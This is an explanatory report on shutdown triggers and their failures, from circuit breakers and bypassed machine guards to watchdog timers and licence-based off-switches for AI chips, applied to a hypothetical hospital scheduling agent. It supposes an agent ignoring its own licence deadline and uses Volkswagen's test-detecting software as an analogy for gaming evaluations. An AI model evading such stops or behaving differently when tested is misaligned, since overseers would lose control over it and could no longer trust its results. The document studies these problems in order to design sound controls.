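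On Monday 4 January, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m., which halted trading. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in seven minutes, amid the heaviest trading of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at around 10 a.m., half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker late that night.

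Unlike boilers, investors can react to a shutdown threshold before it is reached. After the first halt, they knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Anyone who might want to sell later had a reason to sell immediately, and each sale pushed prices closer to the second threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, prices swing more as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data support the model's predictions. The breaker can leave investors in the model better or worse off, so the paper doesn't conclude that all circuit breakers are harmful.

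It is harder to say how much of the Chinese crash the breaker caused. Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* quotes a spokesman for the regulator, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its negative effect outweighed its positive one. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. With only two bad days to study, it is hard to separate a rush to sell before the halt from the selling that bad news would have caused anyway. The gap between the thresholds still looks like a design mistake, because after a pause meant to calm investors, it left almost no room for trading before a closure that gave them a reason to panic.

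### A stopped train with its doors locked

London Underground trains have emergency alarm handles for passengers. If someone pulls one while any part of the train is at a platform, the emergency brakes come on. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with most emergencies better than in a tunnel. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), 2014) describes how this sensible rule led to problems.

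On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor drifted into a busy train as it was leaving Holland Park. A passenger pulled the emergency handle, and the train stopped after about five metres with the front of its first car in the tunnel. The driver then had to investigate before opening the doors, because anyone who stepped out in the tunnel might touch a live rail. If the whole train had still been at the platform, he would have had to open the doors first.

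Passengers set off seven alarms in under three minutes, but the driver could talk to only one car at a time. He heard "fight" when people were shouting "fire", thought only one alarm had gone off, and walked back into the train without his radio. Controllers saw on camera that passengers were climbing out through the gaps between cars, but had no way to tell him. He opened the doors almost four minutes after the train had stopped. By then, about thirteen people, including at least two children, had reached the platform through the gaps.

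RAIB found that passengers had faced virtually no risk from fire. The smoke seemed to cease when the train stopped, because the faulty motor was no longer working. But the stop also frightened people into climbing over barriers above an electrified track, though nobody reported an injury. Another train had to wait in the tunnel behind.

RAIB made six recommendations, including better alarm controls, training for several alarms at once, and a rule that drivers carry their radios. By October 2015 the rail regulator had listed all six as implemented (Eyles, 2015). But much the same thing happened at Clapham Common on 5 May 2023. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) reports that about 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves out of a smoky train that had stopped with two cars in the tunnel. London Underground had used Holland Park as a training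 example for several years, but RAIB thought one possible factor was that the company had not fully applied and retained what it had learned.

### Stopping in the right order

At Holland Park, the danger came from what happened after the stop. In a process plant, shutting down in the wrong order can itself cause a disaster.

Some chemical reactors run reactions that give off heat. A pump feeds in the ingredients, a stirrer mixes them, and cooling water removes the heat. Cutting all the power stops the feed, but it also stops the cooling while the ingredients already in the reactor keep reacting. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases heat even faster, until the reactor bursts or a relief valve vents the contents. A safer procedure shuts off the feed first, keeps the cooling and stirring going until the reaction dies down, releases the pressure in a controlled way, and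 cuts the power last.

Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Designers work out the order of steps in advance and add relief valves and physical containment in case the automatic system fails. Machinery standards similarly distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power. Even when a US court closes a dangerous workplace, it cannot bar the people needed to shut it down safely.

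Unlike a plain power cut, a sequenced shutdown relies on pumps, valves and controls that must keep working during the emergency. A plant that needs cooling after a trip therefore also needs backup power to run it.

Unfinished work creates a similar problem for an AI agent. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. If the hospital's agent loses access halfway through a shift swap, it may have taken a nurse off Tuesday night without assigning a replacement.

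### When "off" is safe

A reactor trip is usually harmless to the public because other power stations can take over, the grid can absorb the loss of one plant, and NRC inspectors follow up on every unplanned trip. Each of the other cases lacked a working fallback, a way to keep the stop from spreading, or a sensible procedure for restarting.

A fallback has to be ready when the stop happens. Holland Park station had extra staff that day because of the nearby Notting Hill Carnival, but only one of them was free to patrol the platforms. Sometimes there may be no fallback. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not bring the water back for days.

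Stopping a machine may also stop a safety function that people had overlooked. In July 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, responded to a fire on a parked locomotive and shut off its engine, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying the train's air brakes, and the crew had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

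A shutdown rule can allow a restart after a fixed time or only once there is evidence that the problem has been fixed. China's circuit breaker let trading resume after 15 minutes whether or not anything had changed, so investors returned with their original reasons to sell and a new one. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, US aviation regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a date for its return, though they let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. They lifted the ban in November 2020, only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Waiting for evidence is safer if the system may still be faulty, but the fallback then has to last as long as the investigation, which in this case was 20 months.

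### The hospital after years of reliance

In the first year with the scheduling agent, the hospital's ward managers still remember how to schedule by hand, so a false trip is only a nuisance. Suppose the agent goes badly wrong once in five years and leaves 500 hours of shifts uncovered if nobody stops it. Without a trigger, that averages 100 uncovered hours a year. A trigger that catches every such failure but also fires falsely twice a year will cause an average of 2.2 stops a year. If each handover to the managers leaves 20 hours uncovered, the total is 44 hours a year, so the trigger more than halves the harm.

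A few years later the managers are out of practice, and each handover leaves 60 hours uncovered. The total is now 132 hours a year, so the hospital would do better without the trigger, even though the trigger has not changed.

The loss of skill can also distort the benefit condition. As managers get slower at scheduling by hand, the estimate of hours saved goes up, which can make it easier to keep the agent's licence even if the agent has not improved. The hospital could avoid this by comparing the agent with a fixed baseline, such as the time practised managers needed before the hospital started using the agent.

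Regular practice would help preserve the fallback. Managers could schedule one ward by hand each week, which would also show whether they still have the information they need. The recurrence at Clapham Common suggests that someone needs to keep such a programme going long after the incident that prompted it.

The hospital can also make the stop less disruptive by keeping the last approved schedule in force when the licence lapses, while a simple program completes or cancels any unfinished swaps. Managers would then only need to correct an existing schedule, which takes less skill than writing a new one.

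### Many agents on one trigger

If 200 hospitals use the same agent, false trips are much harder to cope with when the hospitals share a trigger. If each hospital has its own licensing program, and each program fires falsely on two random days a year, about one hospital is without its agent on any given day, and staff from elsewhere can help. The chance that ten or more are without it at once is below one in a million. If all 200 licences depend on one server that fails on two days a year, the average number of stops is the same, but on those two days all the hospitals need help and have no staff to spare for each other. Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users at once.

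Separate triggers don't solve the problem if one agent's stop can disrupt another's work, much as stops spread on the grid. Suppose a second agent plans surgery using the scheduling agent's staff list. When the scheduling agent stops, the surgery agent has no list, its measured benefit collapses, and it loses its licence too. A low benefit score can come from a fault in the agent or from trouble elsewhere, and the impedance measurement in 2003 had the same limitation. Waiting a day before acting on a low score would prevent some of these false trips, but it would also let a failing agent run for another day.

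Like the Chinese investors, managers who can see the estimate of hours saved falling towards the minimum may rush through weeks of schedule changes before the licence lapses. These hasty changes could lower the estimate further.

Sometimes it is right to stop every agent at once. If all 200 hospitals run the same model and it has a dangerous flaw, stopping the agents one by one leaves most hospitals exposed for longer. A sensible compromise might be to stop every agent immediately when there is positive evidence of danger, and to stagger the stops when the renewal signal is merely missing. However, someone who could block the signal without revealing any danger could then keep some agents running longer.

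### Stops that never happened

Only the reactor counts give an approximate rate. Investigators and economists studied the blackout, the Chinese market circuit breaker and the two Underground incidents because they went badly, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often similar stops do no harm.

A log of trips also omits the times when the trigger should have acted but didn't. NRC staff compile their scram count from the event reports that plants have to file, so the count excludes reactors that should have tripped but kept running. Missed trips are usually discovered only if a test finds the fault or an accident follows. Perez recounts that in 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensate. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. If the pressure had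 dropped by itself, the same misjudgement might never have appeared in any public record.

Incident records can omit even visible events. One official incident form from Holland Park did not mention that passengers had climbed out, and London Underground's senior managers learned of it from a newspaper and the television news.

It is also hard to identify stops that prevented an accident, because the log may show only that the system stopped and nothing bad happened, whether or not the trip was needed. Raw counts therefore tend to make triggers look more overcautious than they are, which can make people more tempted to bypass them.

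The hospital could get better evidence by sampling the days on which the licence renewed. Someone could check one such day in twenty by hand to see whether the agent had earned its renewal. The results would give an estimate of missed trips, which a log of shutdowns cannot provide.

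## Industrial records of bypassed and falsified protections

A log of trips also omits triggers that someone has switched off. Reliability formulas usually omit them too, because they account only for triggers that break. The most complete figures on deliberate disabling come from German metalworking, where accident investigators repeatedly found that someone had deliberately disabled a machine's guards.

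### How often workers bypass machine guards

Many machine tools sit behind a door with an interlock, which stops the machine when the door is open. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied how often people disable such protections, and why. HVBG, an association of German accident insurers that later became part of the national body, DGUV, published the study. The researchers collected general opinions from 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists. Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed device on a routine visit, which gave details of 202 machines.

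The best-known result, that workers bypass about 37% of protective devices, comes from respondents' estimates rather than a count. According to DGUV's annexes to the report, respondents thought on average that 14.1% of devices were permanently bypassed and another 22.7% temporarily. Company safety specialists put the total at 32%, and inspectors at 38%. Individual estimates varied widely. The insurers' own later publications nevertheless describe the study as showing that people tampered with over a third of all devices.

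A second survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, covers 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists, estimated that workers bypass protections on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. This total is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's, which is a share of devices rather than machines, and the later survey covered many industries. But a machine counts as bypassed if any of its devices is, so the share of machines should normally be higher than the share of devices. A real decline is therefore plausible, and 57% of respondents thought that tampering had become less common over the past decade.

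In a study of computer-controlled machine tools commissioned by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, managers and operators said that defeating interlocks was the norm. The sample was too small to estimate a national rate.

Even the lower German figures would far outweigh the failure rates used in reliability calculations. Suppose an interlock has a 1% probability of failing on demand, and 10% of machines run with theirs permanently bypassed. The average probability of a missed trip is then about 11%, which is too high even for SIL 1, the least demanding safety level. The true figure is probably higher, because people often bypass a guard temporarily to reach into the machine, which is when they most need it.

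Estimates of the resulting injuries are rough. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 a year in Germany. About a fifth of the 202 machines in the first study had already had an accident or a near miss, but the bypass was not always the cause, and the study had no comparison group of machines with working guards.

### Why they do it

In the general questionnaire, 43% of the reasons respondents gave for why people bypass guards concerned time (faster work, pressure to perform, or higher output). Another 15% concerned convenience, and only 11% concerned ignorance or underestimation of the danger.

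The answers about individual machines were similar. About a quarter mentioned faster work, and about as many a better view of what the machine was doing. In 9% of cases the job could not be done at all with the guard working. (The operators themselves answered these questions for only 71 of the 202 machines. Inspectors answered most of the rest.)

Neither questionnaire covered false trips directly. The closest evidence is about the stops that guards cause when someone has to clear a jam or adjust a tool. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults as one of the tasks for which people most often bypass guards. In the earlier one, workers estimated that clearing a fault would take 59% longer on average without the bypass, but only 68 people answered and a few very large estimates pulled the average up. These stops are not false trips in the strict sense, because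 an interlock that stops a machine when its door opens is working as designed, but the difference matters little to a worker who only wants to look inside.

The Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing eleven people, is a clearer case of people silencing a trigger because of false alarms. Its general alarm was set not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. The rig's owner, Transocean, defended the setting as a normal way to keep minor local alarms from waking the whole crew.

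Experience can also convince people that a bypass is safe. Inspectors in the German study rated the danger from the bypasses they found at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. The psychologists on the project thought operators gave lower ratings because they had worked through long stretches in which nothing went wrong. The company tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and in 14% it expected operators to use one.

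### Removing the reason to bypass

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, treats defeating them as a design problem. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. *Stop manipulation*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the designer's steps in order. The designer first asks whether anyone would have a reason to defeat the interlock and, if so, tries to remove that reason, for instance by adding an operating mode for setting up the machine. If the reason cannot be removed, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat.

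An extra mode might let a trained worker watch the process with the door open while the machine runs slowly. The German data suggest that such modes would help in many cases but not all. Workers had bypassed a guard for normal automatic production on 100 machines, and 60 of these offered no safe way to do the manual work that production required. The other 40 did, and people bypassed their guards anyway, often because the guard slowed the work or blocked the view. (Another chapter of the same report puts the share without a safe alternative at only 30% to 40%.)

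People may also bypass protections less often when those protections get in the way less. A light curtain, which stops the machine when something breaks a beam, needs no door. In the later survey, 15% of respondents said that people often or constantly bypass devices of this general kind, compared with 45% for movable guards such as doors. Light curtains cannot replace every door, however, because they do not stop flying fragments.

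Audi's safety manager at Neckarsulm said workers on older hand-operated presses used to bypass a rear gate so they could clear scrap without halting production. Automated presses ran more reliably, so workers no longer needed to reach in and had no reason to bypass the gate.

### Coded interlocks and firm managers

If people still have a reason to bypass an interlock, designers can make that harder. A coded interlock accepts only a matching part fixed to the door. ISO 14119 calls the coding low-level if there are up to nine variants, medium-level from 10 to 1,000, and high-level above that. With more variants, a spare part from another machine is less likely to work.

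Higher coding should deter casual tampering, which was most of what the inspectors found. About three quarters of the bypasses required no specially made or bought tool. The average bypass took 12 minutes, though some took up to three hours. Two engineers at Euchner wrote in the German report that a better switch only makes bypassing harder, and that workers under enough pressure will still manage it. They called a race against operators' ingenuity hopeless. Their scepticism carries some weight because Euchner profits from selling coded interlocks.

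Managers' attitudes are associated with a larger difference. In the later survey, people bypassed protections on 33% of machines in companies where a supervisor had knowingly tolerated it, and on 23% elsewhere. Permanent bypasses were almost twice as common, at 10.9% against 5.7%, and the share of companies reporting an accident caused by tampering was also almost twice as high. This is only a correlation, and companies with badly designed machines may both need and tolerate more bypasses. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most tampering on protection that does not suit how people have to use the machine.

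### Bypasses with a time limit

Process plants allow some bypasses openly. A technician who needs to repair or test a pressure sensor may have to disconnect it while the plant keeps running. Under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, someone must authorise and log the bypass. The standard also requires the plant to control the risk another way in the meantime, such as by having an operator watch a second gauge. Good permits also state when the bypass will end.

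The time limit matters because temporary bypasses tend to stay in place. In the German study, people who had bypassed a guard for a particular task left it bypassed during automatic production in 69% of cases, although 90% of bypasses could be reversed quickly. Four eight-hour bypasses a year would add only about 0.4 percentage points to a trigger's probability of failing on demand. If someone forgets to end one and it lasts six months, the trigger is disabled for half the year.

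This is indirect evidence that expiry dates would help, since the German machines had no such permits. A log also helps engineers find false trips, because they can see repeated requests to bypass the same sensor. The German researchers pointed out that when operators quietly bypass a guard, nobody complains to the manufacturer, so the fault that made the bypass attractive never gets fixed. But if managers approve every extension without looking, expiry dates add paperwork without limiting how long a bypass lasts.

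### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

Workers who bypass a guard usually want to keep the machine running, not to hurt anyone, but safety systems have also been attacked maliciously. In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. They installed malicious software, later named Triton, designed to interfere with those controllers. US prosecutors, who charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute, said Triton could have let the plant run unsafely while appearing to operate normally.

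The attack failed because the controllers failed safe. Each had three processors that checked one another, and when a check failed in August 2017, the controllers shut down part of the plant. The owner called in investigators, who found the intrusion. Engineers had mistaken an earlier shutdown in June for a mechanical fault and restarted the plant with the attackers still inside its network.

This is good evidence for fail-safe design, but it has an important limit. The shutdown exposed a mistake in the attackers' software. If all three processors had accepted the software, it might have left the plant with a silent failure. Voting between the processors would not have helped, because they all run the same program.

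Process-safety engineers try to keep safety systems separate from the ordinary controls, with their own sensors, computers and valves, so that one fault or intruder cannot disable both. At the Saudi plant the safety controllers were separate machines, but attackers could reach them through the network. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. As with the German machine guards, daily use had weakened the protection that the design called for. A single case cannot show how much risk separation removes, but this one does show that someone has to check periodically that the separation still exists.

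### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions test without anyone touching the measuring equipment. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory while a car followed a fixed driving pattern. Software in the cars recognised these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on, but in ordinary driving the controls removed less pollution.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using this software in about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The company then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

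Volkswagen gamed the laboratory test. Passing it gave the company permission to sell the cars, much as a good enough score renews a licence under a benefit condition. Repeating the test would have produced the same false result, however accurate the instruments were, because the cars behaved differently whenever they were being tested.

Measurements in normal use exposed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval procedure. Road tests are harder to cheat but less repeatable, because traffic, hills and weather vary, so regulators have to allow a wider margin.

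### Hardware that erases its own keys

Another defence is to make tampering a reason to stop. Banks and other organisations keep cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that protect payments and messages, in sealed modules. If sensors in the module detect an attempt to open it, a circuit erases the keys so that a thief can't use them. The US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140, requires this response at its higher levels when someone opens a cover. At the highest level, the module must detect attempts to break in from any side and guard against abnormal temperatures and voltages that an attacker might use to make it malfunction.

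The circuit erases the keys whatever sets off the sensor, whether an attack, a flat backup battery, careless maintenance or a very cold delivery van. As with any other trigger, greater sensitivity means fewer missed trips but more false ones, except that here a false trip destroys the keys. If each of 10,000 modules erased itself by mistake once in 500 years on average, the owners would lose the keys in about twenty modules every year.

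Owners can keep a backup of the keys, often divided among several people so that none of them can restore it alone. Accidental erasure is then only a nuisance, but a thief could also steal the backup.

### Forcing a stop

If a system stops when someone tampers with it, anyone who can tamper with it can stop it. A phone set to erase itself after ten wrong passcodes protects its owner's data from a thief, but it also lets a child playing with the phone delete the owner's photographs. Phone makers reduce this risk by increasing the wait between attempts, and a backup covers most of the remaining risk. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, because a stranger who knows only the username can lock the owner out.

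Perez notes that anyone present can press an escalator's stop button, with or without good cause. This is tolerable because the person pressing it is usually visible and the escalator is easy to restart. An attacker on a computer network may be unseen and far away, and will prefer targets where a shutdown does the most harm.

An attacker can also disable the trigger by causing repeated false trips. *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, points out that a burglar can defeat an alarm without breaking it by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable.

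### How people might weaken an AI trigger

Staff could bypass the hospital scheduling agent's trigger in the same way, whatever the agent is inclined to do. At the rates in the earlier example, they would see ten false stops for every justified one. After the third or fourth false one, someone in IT might set the licence to renew automatically over a holiday weekend and forget to change it back.

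That bypass would be harder to notice than a disabled door switch. The German inspectors recorded software changes in only 4 of 126 descriptions of how people had bypassed a device, and DGUV warns that such changes are found only through close analysis. Nearly every bypass of an AI trigger would be a software change. Someone could lower the required number of hours saved or lengthen the licence by editing one line in a settings file.

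The hospital could adopt the plants' permit system. An override would need a named person's approval, appear on the ward managers' screens and expire after, say, 48 hours. Repeated overrides would prompt someone to repair the program that estimates hours saved. Keeping the last approved schedule in force would also give people less reason to bypass a stop, because the stop would cause little disruption.

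Stops forced by an attacker need separate treatment. If the licence lapses whenever the hospital detects tampering with its records, an intruder could shut down the wards' scheduling agent by damaging a single file. Ignoring the damage would be worse if the agent could do serious harm unsupervised. A practised fallback and a separate trigger for each hospital would limit what an attacker gains. A person should find out what happened to the file before anyone restores the licence.

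A run of unexplained false trips may come from an intruder's mistakes or from an attempt to get the trigger switched off, yet staff will be tempted to relax the trigger. The engineers at the Saudi plant had a warning in June and restarted the plant.

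## Software and chips that stop unless renewed

Workers gain by bypassing a machine guard because the machine keeps running without it. Cutting off a stay-alive signal offers no such advantage because it stops the system. The main weakness of this design is that the signal can keep arriving after the reason for sending it has gone.

### Watchdog timers

Many small computers, such as those in cars and spacecraft, have a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the computer when it runs down to zero. The software has to keep resetting the counter, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program freezes, the resets stop and the computer restarts. Some designs shut the system down instead and wait for a repair.

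Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, tells how the lack of one ended a space mission. In May 1994 a computer on Clementine, a spacecraft that had just mapped the Moon, locked up and apparently left its thrusters firing. Controllers on the ground sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset worked, almost no fuel was left. The designers had set a time limit on thruster firing, but that limit was part of the software that froze. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the team had not used. (The software team later said that a simple watchdog might not have caught the fault.)

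A watchdog can also be running but useless. *Top Two Mistakes With Watchdog Timers* (2010) describes a watchdog that trips after 250 milliseconds unless it is kicked, and a separate hardware clock that triggers a kick every 200 milliseconds. The clock keeps running when the main program hangs, so the watchdog never trips. In some ways this is worse than having no watchdog, because people wrongly believe the system is protected.

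*Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) recommends that every task set a flag when it finishes its work. A small routine restarts the watchdog timer only if all the flags are set, then clears them, so the timer will run out if even one task stops working. The system also has to stay safe until the timer runs out. If a task should run every 5 milliseconds and the watchdog waits 800, the task can be 795 milliseconds late before the watchdog acts.

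Better watchdogs also reject kicks that come too early, since a crashed program may kick at random. They have their own clock, and the software they guard cannot change their settings. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that safety standards such as IEC 61508 now push designers towards independent watchdogs that time individual tasks. Some of these send the computer a challenge it must answer correctly.

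A stop also has to last. Ganssle was present when the software crashed in a gauge that shone gamma rays through hot steel. The watchdog closed the lead shutter, but the crashed program kept executing code and reopened it while a company vice-president had his head in the beam's path. Automatic restarts can also hide faults. Another product restarted up to several thousand times a second, and its users noticed only that it had become slow.

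### Leases and clock errors

A watchdog usually sits beside the computer it guards. But when permission comes over a network, both computers need a way to determine when it expires, even if they can no longer communicate. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) solved this problem for shared files.

In their system, a workstation keeps a local copy of a file so that it does not have to contact the server each time it reads it. The copy comes with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. Once the lease runs out, the workstation has to contact the server again before using its copy. If someone else wants to change the file and the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

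Shorter leases reduce that wait but require more messages. Gray and Cheriton calculated from a recorded workload that keeping copies up to date took 90% fewer messages with a ten-second lease than with asking every time. Total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired, so a longer lease would have saved little more.

Clock errors are dangerous if the workstation's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, because the workstation may then go on using a lease that the server treats as finished. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The two clocks don't have to show the same time if their drift has a known limit, because the server can send the lease's length instead of its end time. The workstation then subtracts the time the message took and an allowance for clock error. A 24-hour licence checked against a clock that runs 1% slow would last about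 15 minutes too long, and one checked against a stopped clock would never expire.

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not participants that break the rules. The workstation checks its own lease, which is reasonable when the lease covers a file copy. Letting an AI agent check its own is unwise, because the agent might do better by ignoring the deadline. In the hospital example, the schedule database should use its own clock to check the scheduling agent's licence, and refuse any changes from the agent after the licence expires.

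### Apoptotic computing

Many cells in the body destroy themselves unless they keep receiving chemical signals to stay alive. Biologists call this orderly self-destruction apoptosis. A dividing cell receives a death signal along with its growth signal, and it survives only if a separate signal cancels the death signal. This probably protects the body from cells that never stop dividing.

Sterritt and Hinchey's *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* proposed building the same default into software agents. Their example comes from earlier work on agents that move between computers. A university retired a computer and some years later gave its name to a new one, which then received emails up to three years old that had been waiting in the network. An agent that arrived that late with valid credentials might install an obsolete upgrade and bring down the network. If the agent had needed continual permission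 to exist, it would have destroyed itself years earlier.

The proposal distinguishes three signals. A heartbeat shows that a component is running, and a pulse also shows how healthy it is. The stay-alive signal goes to the agent and confirms that the agent is still working in the right context and behaving properly. This is more than a watchdog checks and is closer to a benefit condition.

Sterritt's *Apoptotic Robotics* calls death by default "strong" apoptotic computing and self-destruction on command "weak". A command may never reach an agent on a hostile computer, and a robot that adapts may learn to ignore the command. Sterritt accepts that death by default is too extreme for some systems and offers a milder state called quiescence, or self-sleep. Tech Briefs (2018) describes a NASA version in which the signal determines whether a system stays alive, sleeps or destroys itself. Sleep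 would suit the hospital better than self-destruction, because investigators would want the agent's records intact.

The main application was a NASA concept called ANTS, a swarm of 1,000 tiny spacecraft that would explore the asteroid belt some time after 2020. "Workers" would each carry one instrument, "rulers" would direct them, and "messengers" would relay data. A round-trip message to Earth could take more than 40 minutes, so the rulers would have to make decisions without waiting for instructions. A ruler would withdraw the stay-alive signal from a worker that had hit an asteroid, or from one that was disrupting the others and had failed to repair itself. Another worker would then reconfigure itself to fill the gap. The same would happen to a craft whose batteries no longer recharged properly.

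The design therefore included a fallback, which is easier to arrange with 1,000 similar spacecraft than with one scheduling agent. But the design assumed a private, trusted network, and Sterritt and Hinchey did not explain how a ruler would tell harmful behaviour from merely unusual behaviour.

Little of this seems to have been built. Sterritt and Hinchey said the general proposal could only be "put out there" as a concept, because software agents had no agreed security standard. Sterritt later mentioned several NASA patents and a master's dissertation by Jones, who had implemented stay-alive signals and self-destruction to study how much memory they needed. In 2018 NASA was still looking for partners to develop the method. None of these accounts includes a test in space or a measured rate of missed or false trips.

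### Chips that need a licence

More recent proposals apply the idea to AI chips, whose owners may not want them to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that an ordinary off switch would not be enough, because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block works as follows.

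1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a new random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
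5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing some small job that the chip needs, such as routing data.

The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so the block needs no clock. But an allowance meant to last a day would last two days on a chip running at half speed. The allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so a chip that restarts while the authoriser is unreachable cannot run, even if its last licence was recent.

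Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion. To unlock the chip, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Any single block can stop the chip, which makes missed trips unlikely but false trips more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of locking by mistake, about 1% of chips would fail every year. Petrie thinks chipmakers can control this risk with the testing they already do on other circuits. Copies of one design could also share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography with some that use none.

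*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead relies on one "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this easier to protect physically, but notes that everything then depends on one part. The cheapest option would be to adapt chips' existing performance counters, but engineers designed those for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari also describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. This is closer to pausing the chip than to permanently disabling it, and might let its owner save work in progress.

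None of these designs appears to exist as a working AI chip. In April 2026, Ansari rated embedded off-switches as still needing research and cited an earlier finding that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. Ansari also quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the chips into use would take another four years. Petrie's paper presents a design but reports no test chip.

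Some of the necessary technology already exists. Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks, and the H100 can prove which firmware it is running. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration, built with the start-up Mithril Security, that shows how an owner could lease a model to an untrusted customer on secure hardware. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports that another start-up programmed an H100 to send signals to Google data centres, which can help establish where the chip is but does not stop it.

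Chipmakers and legislators may not want chips that stop unless renewed. Nvidia says that kill switches "create single points of failure" and compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with a built-in back door. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. The US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips, explicitly rules out kill switches, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

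### How long should a licence last?

The hospital can set up an expiring licence today, because it controls the schedule database. Suppose the licence lasts 24 hours and a renewal service resets it to 24 hours every six hours. If the service fails, the agent can keep working for 18 to 24 hours, depending on when the licence was last renewed, which is usually enough time to fix a server.

If the hospital revokes the agent's permission by refusing further renewals, the agent keeps running for the 18 to 24 hours left on its licence. The remaining time that protects the wards from an outage also delays the shutdown of a bad agent. In general, a licence of length L renewed every R hours survives any outage shorter than L − R and lets a revoked agent run for up to L. Renewing more often brings the two figures closer together, but the first can never exceed the second.

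To see how the length matters, suppose the renewal service fails four times a year and each outage lasts three hours on average, with long outages rarer than short ones (an exponential distribution). As in the earlier example, the agent goes badly wrong once in five years, and a false stop leaves 20 hours of shifts uncovered while practised ward managers take over. Suppose also that a revoked agent leaves two hours of shifts uncovered for every hour it keeps running.

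| Licence | Renewed every | Outage always survived | Longest run-on | False stops per year | Uncovered hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | 0.004 | 8.5 |
| 12 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 12 hours | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 hours | 0.6 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2.4 | 49 |

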